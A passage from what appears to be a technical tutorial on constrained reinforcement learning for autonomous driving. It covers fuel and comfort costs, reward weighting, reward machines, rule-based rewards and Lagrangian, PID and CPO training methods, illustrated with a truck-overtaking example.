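$$F = 0.000341 + 0.0000583\,P + 0.000001\,P^2$$

With the 2,000 kg car in that study, and assuming $\eta$ = 0.92, the truck scene looks like this:

| | Behind the truck, 22 m/s | At the limit, 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
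| Air drag | 152 N | 283 N |
| Rolling resistance | 246 N | 279 N |
| Power | 9.5 kW | 18.3 kW |
| Fuel per 100 km | 4.5 litres | 5.8 litres |

Air drag is 1.86 times as high at 30 m/s as at the truck's speed, since it grows with the square of speed. Fuel use per kilometre rises by only 30%, because rolling resistance grows slowly and the engine burns some fuel just to keep running. Over ten kilometres, staying behind the truck saves 0.13 litres and adds two minutes. These figures leave out the truck's shelter from the wind, which would increase the saving.

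Changing speed uses extra fuel. If the car slows to 22 m/s, it burns about 0.08 litres in the eight seconds it takes to accelerate back to 30 m/s at 1 m/s². Covering the same distance at a steady 30 m/s takes 0.01 litres. To save fuel, the car should stay behind the truck or pull out before it has to brake.

The fitted curve ignores gears. A more detailed method uses an engine map, a table of measured fuel rates for each combination of engine speed and torque. Gupta and Canova (2021), in *Eco-Driving of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles with Sequence-to-Sequence Prediction*, combined such a map with models of the transmission and battery. The combined model's estimate of total fuel use was within 4% of laboratory measurements over a standard test drive. A third option is to train a neural network to reproduce the results of a slower simulator. Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) did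 this in *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* because the US Environmental Protection Agency's emission model takes about three minutes per scenario.

Designers should check a fuel model at the speeds where the policy will drive. Jayawardana and Wu (2022), in *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, use the Virginia Tech formula with other coefficients in city traffic at up to 15 m/s. At 30 m/s, these coefficients give about 160 litres per 100 km.

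Electric cars recover some energy when they brake, so battery power can be negative. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) compares two energy costs for such a car. The simple one grows with the size of any acceleration or braking, so it discourages the braking that recharges the battery. The other rises with power drawn and falls with power recovered. A policy cannot lower this second cost by speeding up and braking repeatedly, because each cycle loses energy. Sun and colleagues chose a cost between these two, in which braking neither raises nor lowers the total.

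### Why fuel needs a budget and a travel time

A trip budget suits fuel use because a car can offset a burst of acceleration by coasting later, whereas it can't offset a collision. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for an Energy-Efficient Driver Assistance System* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues, 2023) optimizes fuel use through the reward and uses an action filter to prevent collisions.

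The designer can also state a budget in physical units. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an average power limit in watts, so the designer doesn't have to find a penalty weight by hand for each setting.

If every trip has to stay within budget, the best action depends on how much of the budget the route so far has used. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) makes this point about electric cars. Two drivers at the same junction should choose differently if one has a nearly empty battery. Adding the remaining charge or fuel to the policy's observations provides the missing information.

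A fuel cost on its own rewards standing still. A parked car with its engine off burns nothing, and the fitted curve gives only 1.2 litres per hour at idle. Measuring fuel per kilometre removes this reward, but the car above then does best at a steady speed of about 17 m/s (61 km/h), which is dangerously slow on a motorway.

Sun and colleagues removed the reward terms for making progress, approaching stops properly and catching green lights, and kept those for energy, safety and comfort. Energy use fell from 215 to 121 kWh, but the average delay per bus rose from 220 to 480 seconds and unscheduled stops rose from 48 to 112. They call the result a degenerate solution. A fuel cost therefore needs to be combined with a travel-time requirement.

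### Acceleration and jerk as measures of comfort

Simulators cannot measure how passengers feel, so designers estimate comfort from acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* also penalizes fast changes in steering, which matter during the two lane changes in overtaking.

There is no agreed threshold for comfortable braking. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, describe about 4 m/s² as comfortable. Yin and colleagues penalise braking above 3 m/s², and Sun and colleagues penalise it above 2 m/s², which is also the threshold for abrupt braking in the German rule R_G2.

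The shape of the cost function matters as much as the threshold. Sun's group squares the jerk, so one large jolt has a higher cost than several small ones that add up to the same jerk, and the policy learns to spread its braking out. The motorway study by Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru divides jerk by its maximum and takes the fourth root. One jolt at 10% of the maximum has a cost of 0.56, while ten jolts at 1% have a total cost of 3.2. This favours the single large jolt, so the squared form is better for passengers.

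Comfort penalties must also stay small enough not to discourage emergency braking. Pictura samples penalty weights separately for each car. Braking from 30 m/s to a stop at 8 m/s² carries a penalty of 3.75 points at the highest comfort weight, while a crash at 30 m/s carries a penalty of only 3 at the lowest collision weight. Braking is still worthwhile because a crashed car stays where it is and earns no further reward.

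### A complete eco-driving problem

Eco-driving means choosing speeds that save fuel, often with advance information about traffic lights. Gupta and Canova wrote out the whole problem for a hybrid car, and solved it by dynamic programming, a conventional optimization method, rather than by reinforcement learning. They divide the route into short stretches $s$ and minimize

$$\sum_s \left(\gamma\, \dot m_s + (1-\gamma)\right)\Delta t_s$$

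Here $\dot m_s$ is the fuel rate, $\Delta t_s$ is the time spent on the stretch, and $\gamma$ (here not a discount factor) sets the balance between fuel and time. The solution has to respect these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed | Between the minimum and maximum for that stretch of road |
| Signal timing | The car reaches each traffic light during a green phase |
| Gap | At least a safe following gap, at most the radar's range of 250 m |
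| Acceleration | Within fixed bounds, for comfort |
| Battery charge | Within fixed bounds throughout, and the same at the end as at the start |
| Torque | Within what the engine and electric motor can deliver at that speed |

Without the condition on the final battery charge, the car could drain its battery and appear to save fuel. The other limits are constraints that apply at each step.

The value of $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between fuel and travel time. If fuel is measured in grams, one second of travel time counts as much as $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ grams. Staying behind the truck for ten kilometres saves about 99 grams but adds 121 seconds, so it is the better choice only if $\gamma$ is above 0.55. The designer's choice of $\gamma$ therefore determines whether the car overtakes, even if the designer hasn't calculated this threshold.

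Good forecasts help reduce both fuel use and travel time. On a simulated 7 km route through Columbus, Ohio, predicting the speed of the car ahead with a network, instead of assuming that the car would hold its speed, cut fuel use from 277 to 268 grams and travel time from 520 to 486 seconds.

### What learned eco-driving has saved

Most research on learned eco-driving concerns traffic lights, where a car can slow down early and arrive on green instead of stopping. In 2022, Jayawardana and Wu simulated a single intersection where every car used their policy. Compared with simulated human drivers, the cars used 18% less fuel, emitted 25% less CO₂ and travelled 20% faster on average. Part of the CO₂ reduction arose because the emission model counts no emissions while a car slows down. Jayawardana and Wu described fuel use and travel time as competing aims and tuned the reward by trial and error.

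Two years later, Jayawardana and colleagues simulated 6,011 intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. CO₂ emissions at intersections fell by 11–22% when all cars took part, and a tenth of the cars achieved 25–50% of that reduction. Traffic flow did not suffer, partly because the researchers switched back to ordinary driving wherever a learned policy reduced it. Savings in earlier studies had ranged from 2% to 56%, so any single figure depends heavily on the test setting.

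The 2026 bus study by Sun and colleagues gives a more sober picture. They simulated eight bus lines on a road in Amsterdam with three signalized intersections, where the lights adapt to traffic and give buses priority. All the buses in this comparison had the same lights:

| Bus control | Energy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard car-following model | 197 kWh | 281 s |
| Learned, double weight on energy | 185 kWh | 238 s |
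| Learned, equal weights | 215 kWh | 220 s |
| Learned, double weight on travel time | 247 kWh | 190 s |

Only the policy that gave energy double weight saved energy, about 6%. With equal weights, the buses used 10% more energy than with the standard model. Including an energy term in the reward therefore does not guarantee savings.

Simple rules can do well too. In *InterSim* (2026), a hand-written eco-driving program used 27.5% less energy per kilometre than seven people in a driving simulator. The comparison covers only the 300 m before the traffic light, so it leaves out the energy needed to speed up again. It also doesn't include a learned policy, so it can't show whether hand-written rules or learned policies are better.

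Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru report that, on motorways, their learned policy gave 29% more distance per unit of fuel than a standard car-following model at speeds above 50 km/h, but only 2% more at lower speeds. The paper gives speed in m/s but uses constants that require km/h. If the program has the same error, it understates air drag by a factor of 13, so the 29% figure needs checking.

### Choosing units and limits

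For the truck scene, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Multiply each cost by the length of the time step. Totals then stay comparable if the simulator switches from 1-second to 0.1-second steps. Jerk needs extra care: going from coasting to braking at 3 m/s² within one step is a jerk of 3 m/s³ with the longer step and 30 with the shorter one.
2. Measure each cost on reference drives. Over ten kilometres, the car needs 0.42 litres at its most economical steady speed, 0.45 behind the truck and 0.58 at the speed limit. At steady speeds, a budget of 0.40 litres is therefore infeasible and one of 0.60 has no effect.
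3. Work out what the limit means on the road. A budget of 0.50 litres allows a steady 26 m/s. At that speed, overtaking the truck takes 40 seconds instead of 20, so the fuel budget doubles the time in the left-hand lane.
4. Check whether the algorithm discounts costs. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted fuel total at 30 m/s is only 0.017 litres, however long the drive. A limit of 0.50 litres would then never take effect.
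5. Divide each cost by its limit, so that 1 always means a fully used budget. A requirement with a limit of zero, such as no speeding at all, needs a reference value instead, for example ten metres gained by speeding.

Several signs during training suggest that a cost or its limit was badly chosen. If the Lagrange multiplier on a cost drops to zero and stays there, the limit is probably too loose. If the multiplier keeps rising, the limit may be infeasible, either alone or in combination with the other limits. A car that always drives slightly too fast suggests a squared speeding cost or a tolerance band. Short bursts of extreme speeding suggest a yes-or-no cost. If the car crawls or parks, the fuel cost outweighs the reward for progress.

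## Putting the requirements into the reward

The simplest way to impose these costs is to subtract them from the reward. The designer gives each cost $c^{(i)}$ a weight $w_i$, and the policy maximizes the total of

$$r_t = \text{progress}_t - w_1\, c^{(1)}_t - w_2\, c^{(2)}_t - \cdots - w_m\, c^{(m)}_t$$

The result is an ordinary reward, so PPO, SAC or any other standard algorithm can train on it without changes. Each weight sets how much progress makes up for one unit of violation.

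### How one weight changes the manoeuvre

Suppose that in the truck scene a column of cars is passing in the left lane at 30 m/s and will take another minute to go by. The ego vehicle can wait behind the truck at 22 m/s or pull into a gap in the column immediately. In that gap it would be 20 m behind the car ahead, although the safe distance at this speed is 34 m.

The car earns $v/30$ points per second for progress and loses $w$ points for every second with too short a gap. Overtaking takes 20 seconds. Leaving out the time for braking and accelerating, the first minute brings these totals:

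| Weight $w$ | Waiting | Overtaking too close | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 44 | 45 | Overtakes |
| 0.80 | 44 | 44 | Either |
| 0.85 | 44 | 43 | Waits |

A small change in $w$ therefore switches the policy from 20 seconds of tailgating to none. A designer willing to accept an average of five seconds per drive cannot choose a weight that reliably produces it, or state that limit in the formula.

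The break-even weight also depends on the scene and on the training settings:

| Change to the example | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| The column passes in 30 seconds | 0.40 |
| The column takes three minutes | 2.40 |
| The truck climbs a hill at 15 m/s | 2.81 |
| Discount factor 0.99, ten steps a second | 0.31 |

A car trained with a weight of 1 waits in the original scene and tailgates in heavier traffic. The designer could choose a weight above every break-even value the car will meet, but early in training the car crashes on most drives, so with a very large penalty it earns the most reward by not moving at all.

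The car also has to incur a penalty before it can learn from that penalty. Yan and colleagues trained one policy on a weighted combination of speed and collision penalties in simulated two-lane traffic, and it collided in every training drive. After training, it completed 8.6% of drives without a collision. On a motorway slip road, the same approach reached 97.3%.

### The risk that a set of weights accepts

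The break-even calculation also works for crashes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend finding the crash rate at which driving earns no more reward than an alternative such as staying parked, and comparing that rate with the risk people accept. MetaDrive's reward fails this check badly. A one-kilometre route adds at least 1,010 points and a crash subtracts 5, so a car that crashes at the start of 99 drives and completes the hundredth still scores higher than a parked one.

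MetaDrive's reward is not unusual. Even the most cautious published reward that Knox and colleagues examined would favour driving over not driving when the policy crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US.

They also found that the reward functions in 13 of 19 research papers rewarded particular ways of driving as well as results. For example, one penalized lane changes, which discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

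A reward that penalizes lack of progress can also penalize a long wait more than a collision. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe how a car blocked by an obstacle then learns to hit it. They attribute this partly to rewards that penalize only the collision itself. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such rewards do not distinguish a near miss from safe driving.

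Abouelazm and colleagues tried to make the weights more transparent. They scaled most terms to a range of 0 to 1 and gave each level of priority a quarter of the weight of the level above, so progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. They then added a risk term with the same priority as progress, based partly on the RSS distance. At simulated junctions with the lightest traffic, the results were:

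| Terms in the reward | Collisions | Drives ending off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Plus driving style and comfort | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| Plus risk | 19.6% | 7.3% |

In the densest traffic, the risk term cut collisions from 62.7% to 38.8%, but drives ending off the road rose from none to 12.8%. The reward still leaves some incentive to hit the obstacle. The car loses 0.125 points per step while standing still, because it is below its desired speed, and 25 points for the gentlest collision. If future rewards are not discounted, waiting 200 steps loses as many points as that collision.

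### Training at large scale

A single reward number suits large training runs, because thousands of simulated cars can collect experience in parallel. But adding up many terms can get in the way. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared a popular summed reward with a simpler one in CARLA. The summed reward includes terms for the right speed, position and heading, which a hand-written program calculates. They varied the mini-batch, the amount of experience that goes into each update, and measured the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction:

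| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of many terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion with multiplied penalties | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, cars trained on the summed reward often did not drive at all. A stationary car still collects the points for position and heading, and training got stuck on this behavior. Some cars also learned to wait at green lights until the next red phase, because they earned points for standing still at red.

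The simpler reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod_k p_{k,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{k,t}$ is 1 while the car keeps a rule and lower while it breaks one, so a factor of 0.5 for speeding halves the reward for progress. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and costs a further $T = 1$. Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small so that the car does not lose by starting to drive early in training.

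The whole route is worth 100 points however long it takes. So in the truck scene, a car that waits a minute loses reward only through discounting or a time limit, while a car that tailgates earns less for every metre it covers. The designer still has to choose the factors, which, like weights, do not specify an explicit limit. But the method scales well, with the score rising from 31 to 64 when training increased from 10 million steps to 300 million.

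### A red-light penalty that lowered every score

A team at the carmaker Xiaomi scaled up further in *DriveZero* (2026), running up to 196,608 simulations in parallel on 96 graphics processors. Its reward also multiplies together the terms for driving quality: lane discipline, distance from the lane centre and from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. It has no term for red lights. In nuPlan, the trained policy scored higher than a replay of the recorded human drivers on all three test sets.

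The team tested such a term in a separate, smaller experiment. Both policies could observe the state of the traffic lights, but only one had red-light compliance as a training objective. The share of red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light. All six nuPlan scores fell too:

| Test set | Other cars | Without red-light term | With red-light term |
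|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Follow the recording | 94.29 | 93.08 |
| Val14 | React to the ego vehicle | 93.19 | 91.35 |
| Test14-hard | Follow the recording | 84.85 | 81.71 |
| Test14-hard | React to the ego vehicle | 85.65 | 82.96 |
| Test14-random | Follow the recording | 93.79 | 92.36 |
| Test14-random | React to the ego vehicle | 93.09 | 91.79 |

The nuPlan score does not include red-light violations, so a car that runs a red light loses points only if something else goes wrong, such as a collision. Any side effect of the new term, such as slower or more hesitant driving, does lower the score, though the experiment does not show which part of the score fell. A developer choosing between the two policies by nuPlan score would pick the one that runs red lights almost twice as often.

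In another comparison, letting the policy observe the lights raised all six scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points, even without the penalty. The designer therefore has to report red-light violations separately or add them to the score.

### Training on three rules of the Highway Code

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, November 2026) puts written law into the reward more directly. Its vision-language-action model has about two billion parameters. The model takes the front camera image, the car's speed and other measurements, and a text instruction such as "turn left". It outputs throttle and steering commands, along with a written explanation.

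The model first learned to copy an automated driver from about 20,000 CARLA images. Reinforcement learning then refined it on three rules from the UK Highway Code:

- **Speed (Rule 125).** The program derives a speed threshold from each of the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. The lowest one applies.
- **Following distance (Rule 126).** The program multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. If rain doubles the distance and fog multiplies it by 1.5, the result is double the distance, not triple.
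- **Giving way (Rule H).** The car must slow down for people at certain crossings and junctions.

To apply the rules, a second, larger vision-language model turns each image into predicates such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian is waiting to cross". This model stays fixed during training and is instructed to give consistent answers, so that a road is not both wet and dry. A logic program called PyReason then works out which rules apply and which thresholds they use.

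The driving model proposes four slightly different actions for each image. A simple model of the car's motion projects where each action would take the car and how fast it would then be going. A rule scores +1 if the projected motion satisfies it, −1 if the motion violates it, and 0 if the rule does not apply. The reward for an action is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{active rules}} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^*\rVert^2$$

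where $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number satisfied, and the last term penalizes the squared difference from the automated driver's action $a^*$.

Averaging makes the penalty for breaking a rule depend on whether other rules also apply. Breaking the rule on giving way lowers the reward by 2.05 points if it is the only rule that applies, but by only 0.68 if the other two also apply. Failing to slow down for a pedestrian is therefore penalized less when there is also a car ahead.

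### Three ways to compare the proposed actions

The training methods compare the four actions with one another, so they need no critic. Each action gets an advantage $A$, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Dagda and colleagues tested three formulas:

- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation: $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R))/\text{std}(R)$.
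- GDPO applies this calculation separately to the rule score and the imitation penalty, then takes the difference: $A_i = A_i^{\text{rule}} - A_i^{\text{imit}}$.
- Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", only subtracts the average: $A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$.

The differences matter when the automated driver itself breaks a rule. Suppose that only the rule on giving way applies, and that the action closest to the automated driver's breaks it:

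| Action | Rule | Imitation penalty | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken | 0.01 | −1.73 | −0.39 | −1.52 |
| B | Kept | 0.02 | +0.59 | +1.02 | +0.52 |
| C | Kept | 0.03 | +0.58 | +0.13 | +0.51 |
| D | Kept | 0.04 | +0.57 | −0.76 | +0.50 |

GDPO puts imitation and compliance on the same scale, so it gives D a lower advantage than A even though D keeps the rule. GRPO has a different weakness. If all four actions kept the rule, GRPO would stretch their small differences in imitation to advantages between −1.34 and +1.34. Dr. GRPO would leave them at 0.015 or less, so imitation would have little influence compared with a broken rule.

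Dr. GRPO did best, if only slightly overall:

| | Copying only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving-way score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The overall pass rates of the three methods differ by less than the variation between training runs, but their results for giving way differ more. The model trained only by copying never slowed down when it had to give way, while the one trained with Dr. GRPO always slowed down. GRPO and GDPO penalize drifting away from the copying model and Dr. GRPO does not, so the advantage formula may not be the only cause of the differences.

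On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues attribute the low starting value to the demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules. Following distance improved much less. A score of 0.80 means the car still broke the rule in about 10% of the images to which it applied.

The researchers then retrained the model three times, leaving one rule out of the reward each time. Without the rule on giving way, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%. Without the speed rule, violations of the rule on giving way rose almost as much, to 5.4%, even though that rule was still in the reward. The researchers conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behavior, but this result suggests that the rules also depend on one another.

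### What an offline test leaves open

In the test, the model proposed actions for about 3,600 stored images without driving, and the same kind of checker that had supplied the reward judged them. If the vision-language model overlooks a pedestrian, the rule on giving way does not apply, and failing to give way lowers neither the reward in training nor the score in the test. The 97.6% therefore measures agreement with the checker. Checking the test images against CARLA's own record of pedestrian positions would be a stronger test.

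On straight roads, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also braked more often, in 38.7% of cases compared with about 30% for the other two methods, and accelerated in only 4% compared with about 10%. The reward has no term for reaching the destination, and single images cannot show whether the car would arrive late or hold up traffic.

Part of the improvement may come from further imitation, because reinforcement learning continued to penalize differences from the automated driver. The average throttle error fell from 47% to 19% during this stage. The study did not include a run with the imitation penalty alone, so it is unclear how much the three rules together contributed.

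### Reward machines: rules that depend on history

All the rewards so far depend on the present scene, possibly with a short projection. The reward for keeping right after overtaking also depends on what happened before, which a reward machine tracks. A reward machine has a set of states, a starting state, and two functions. At each step, the first function uses the current state and the predicates that are true to select the next state, and the second determines the reward.

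A machine for keeping right could have four states:

| State | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping right | In the right-hand lane | Progress |
| Overtaking | In the left-hand lane, no safe space on the right | Progress |
| Return due | In the left-hand lane, safe space on the right for less than 5 seconds | Progress |
| Overdue | In the left-hand lane, safe space on the right for 5 seconds or more | Progress minus a penalty |

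The policy receives the machine's state as an additional observation. The machine also has to count the seconds, for example by moving through a chain of states one step at a time. If a second truck appears, the machine goes back to "overtaking" and the count starts again. The designer still chooses the five seconds and the size of the penalty.

In June 2026, Yan and colleagues combined a reward machine with safe distances. The machine has four states, which distinguish lane keeping from lane changing and safe gaps from unsafe ones. The reward is the car's speed divided by a desired speed while the relevant gaps are safe, and zero otherwise. The desired speed is normally the maximum, but drops to the speed of the vehicle ahead if that vehicle is close and any of the checked gaps is too short.

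This adjustment solves the waiting problem in the truck scene. With the column alongside, the desired speed behind the truck is 22 m/s, so waiting earns the full reward, while tailgating in the left-hand lane earns nothing. However, the machine's four states all follow from the present scene and the car's target lane, so it uses no memory and could not enforce a prompt return to the right.

### Eleven networks and a table of safe actions

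Yan and colleagues used a table of safe actions as well as a reward. Their car can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes, and the table lists which of these actions count as safe for each of the 16 combinations of safe and unsafe gaps to four surrounding vehicles. One network chooses among all four actions. If its choice is unsafe, a network trained without that action chooses among the other three. If that choice is unsafe too, another network chooses between the remaining two. Covering every case takes one network for four actions, four for three actions and six for two actions, or 11 in total. If all four gaps are too short, the table allows only holding the speed, a default that does not guarantee safety.

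The researchers tested the policies in CARLA, in normal traffic and in hostile traffic where neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane. On a two-lane road, these shares of drives were free of collisions:

| Method | Normal traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Limits with a Lagrange multiplier | 96.9% | 37.9% |
| One network, next-best safe action | 100% | 38.0% |
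| Reward machine and 11 networks | 100% | 92.9% |

On a road with more lanes, the full system averaged 7.34 m/s in normal traffic and had no collisions. In hostile traffic, it averaged 6.69 m/s and crashed in 13.4% of drives.

Most of the improvement in hostile traffic came from choosing among the networks. Removing the reward machine lowered the share of collision-free drives on the two-lane road from 92.9% to 87.1%. Removing the additional networks instead lowered it to 38.8%.

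The simulator gave the policy the exact positions of other vehicles. The policy's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the traffic around it started at 5 to 6 m/s. At these speeds, with the braking values from the truck scene, the safe distance behind a car doing 6 m/s is about 11 m, compared with 60 m behind the truck. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works at motorway speeds.

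## Training against explicit limits

In the truck scene, no fixed weight reliably produced an average of five seconds of tailgating per drive. The designer can instead set that average as a cost limit and use the Lagrangian method, which searches for the weight during training. This weight is called the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$.

### The combined objective

For one cost with expected total $J_C(\pi)$ and limit $d$, the method combines reward and constraint in one expression:

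$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training adjusts the policy to raise this value and the multiplier $\lambda$ to lower it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ lowers the value without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the value is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where only the reward remains. Choosing the policy whose lowest value is highest therefore selects the one with the most reward among those within the limit.

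A program can't try every multiplier for every policy, so it alternates between the two:

1. The current policy completes a batch of simulated drives, and the program averages their total cost.
2. The program adjusts the multiplier in proportion to the excess, with a step size $K_I$: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big)$.
3. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO improves the policy, using $\lambda$ as the weight on the cost.

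In the third step, PPO measures each action's advantage against the critic's estimate. The Lagrangian version subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate critics for reward and cost, because a shared critic's estimates would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed.

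Suppose the limit is 7.5, the measured cost is 12, the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The excess of 4.5 raises the multiplier to 0.95. A large multiplier also makes the policy updates larger, so Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1 + \lambda$. The cost's weight in the rescaled objective is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which rises from 33% to 49% in this example.

This can change whether training makes an action more or less likely. If an action brings 2 points more reward and 3 points more cost than expected, its combined advantage before the update is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so training would make it more likely. After the update, its combined advantage is 2 − 2.85 = −0.85, so training makes it less likely.

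The multiplier rises while the cost is above 7.5 and falls while the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. The designer sets a limit in seconds or litres instead of guessing the multiplier, which depends on the units of the reward.

The units still affect training. If the designer scales up all rewards tenfold, the multiplier also has to grow tenfold, which takes longer with the same step size. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the reward and cost gradients, which determine how each update changes the policy, to the same length. In their tests, training then ran almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

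### Why the cost overshoots

In the truck scene, overtaking too close takes 20 seconds and pays off if the multiplier is below 0.80. Suppose that the limit is five seconds, the step size is 0.01, and the policy switches fully to the better manoeuvre after each update:

| Update | Multiplier | Better manoeuvre | Time spent too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | Overtaking | 20 s |
| 2 | 0.93 | Waiting | 0 s |
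| 3 | 0.88 | Waiting | 0 s |
| 4 | 0.83 | Waiting | 0 s |
| 5 | 0.78 | Overtaking | 20 s |

The average over a cycle of four updates is exactly five seconds, but no policy in the cycle achieves it. To average five seconds, a single policy would have to overtake in a quarter of all drives. Real policy networks change more gradually, but their costs can rise above and fall below the limit in the same way.

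Choosing the exact best multiplier at every update would make this worse. The combined objective is linear in $\lambda$, so for a fixed policy the best multiplier is either zero or the largest value allowed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "bang-bang" response. They use an objective that avoids the jump and find the multiplier with a short numerical search. The average cost stayed within its budget in all six test settings.

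Stooke and colleagues traced the oscillation to the update rule. The multiplier adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control, so it keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit and is highest just when the cost gets there. By then it is too high, and the policy becomes overcautious. They added two terms to the rule, which turn it into the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control common in industry:

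$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess $J_C - d$, and $I$ is the running sum of excesses, which cannot fall below zero. The last term, $\partial$, is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the plain method again.

The next table continues the example with a limit of 7.5 and $K_I$ = 0.1. It assumes the same series of costs for both rules to make them comparable:

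| Measured cost | Plain multiplier | With proportional term, $K_P$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The proportional term makes the multiplier highest when the violation is largest and lowers it quickly afterwards. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the policy is still within the limit, for example when the cost rises from 4 to 7.

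In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in Safety Gym, a benchmark where robots must reach goals without touching hazards. With the plain rule, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. A larger step size removed the oscillation but lowered the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. The proportional term damped the oscillation and kept the reward high.

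Later evidence for the PID rule is less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and the plain rule, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms add settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) takes the control-based approach further, with a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. It reduced oscillation, but only in simulated tests. It is sensible to start with the plain rule and add the proportional term if the cost keeps oscillating.

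### Limiting each policy step

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the delay by checking the limit at every update. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapted it to driving. From the current network parameters $\theta_k$, each update solves

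$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $c$ is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's behavior. CPO therefore chooses the update to increase reward as much as possible while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and changing the policy by no more than $\delta$. It computes new multipliers for each update, so they don't depend on past costs above the limit.

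Sometimes no permitted step brings the cost down to the limit. If the cost is 12, the limit is 7.5, and the largest permitted step lowers the cost by only 2, CPO ignores the reward and lowers the cost to about 10. Wen and colleagues found this recovery step unsuitable when the high cost comes from a dangerous situation and the policy already drives well elsewhere. They let several simulated cars gather experience in parallel and update the policy only from batches for which a permitted step can meet the limit. If no batch qualifies, they use the recovery step. The policy therefore often learns nothing from the batches in which the limit was hardest to meet.

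CPO's guarantee is only approximate, because the method replaces the true reward and cost with linear estimates. CPO is also slower per update. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Most of the driving studies since then use Lagrange multipliers.

### What an average hides

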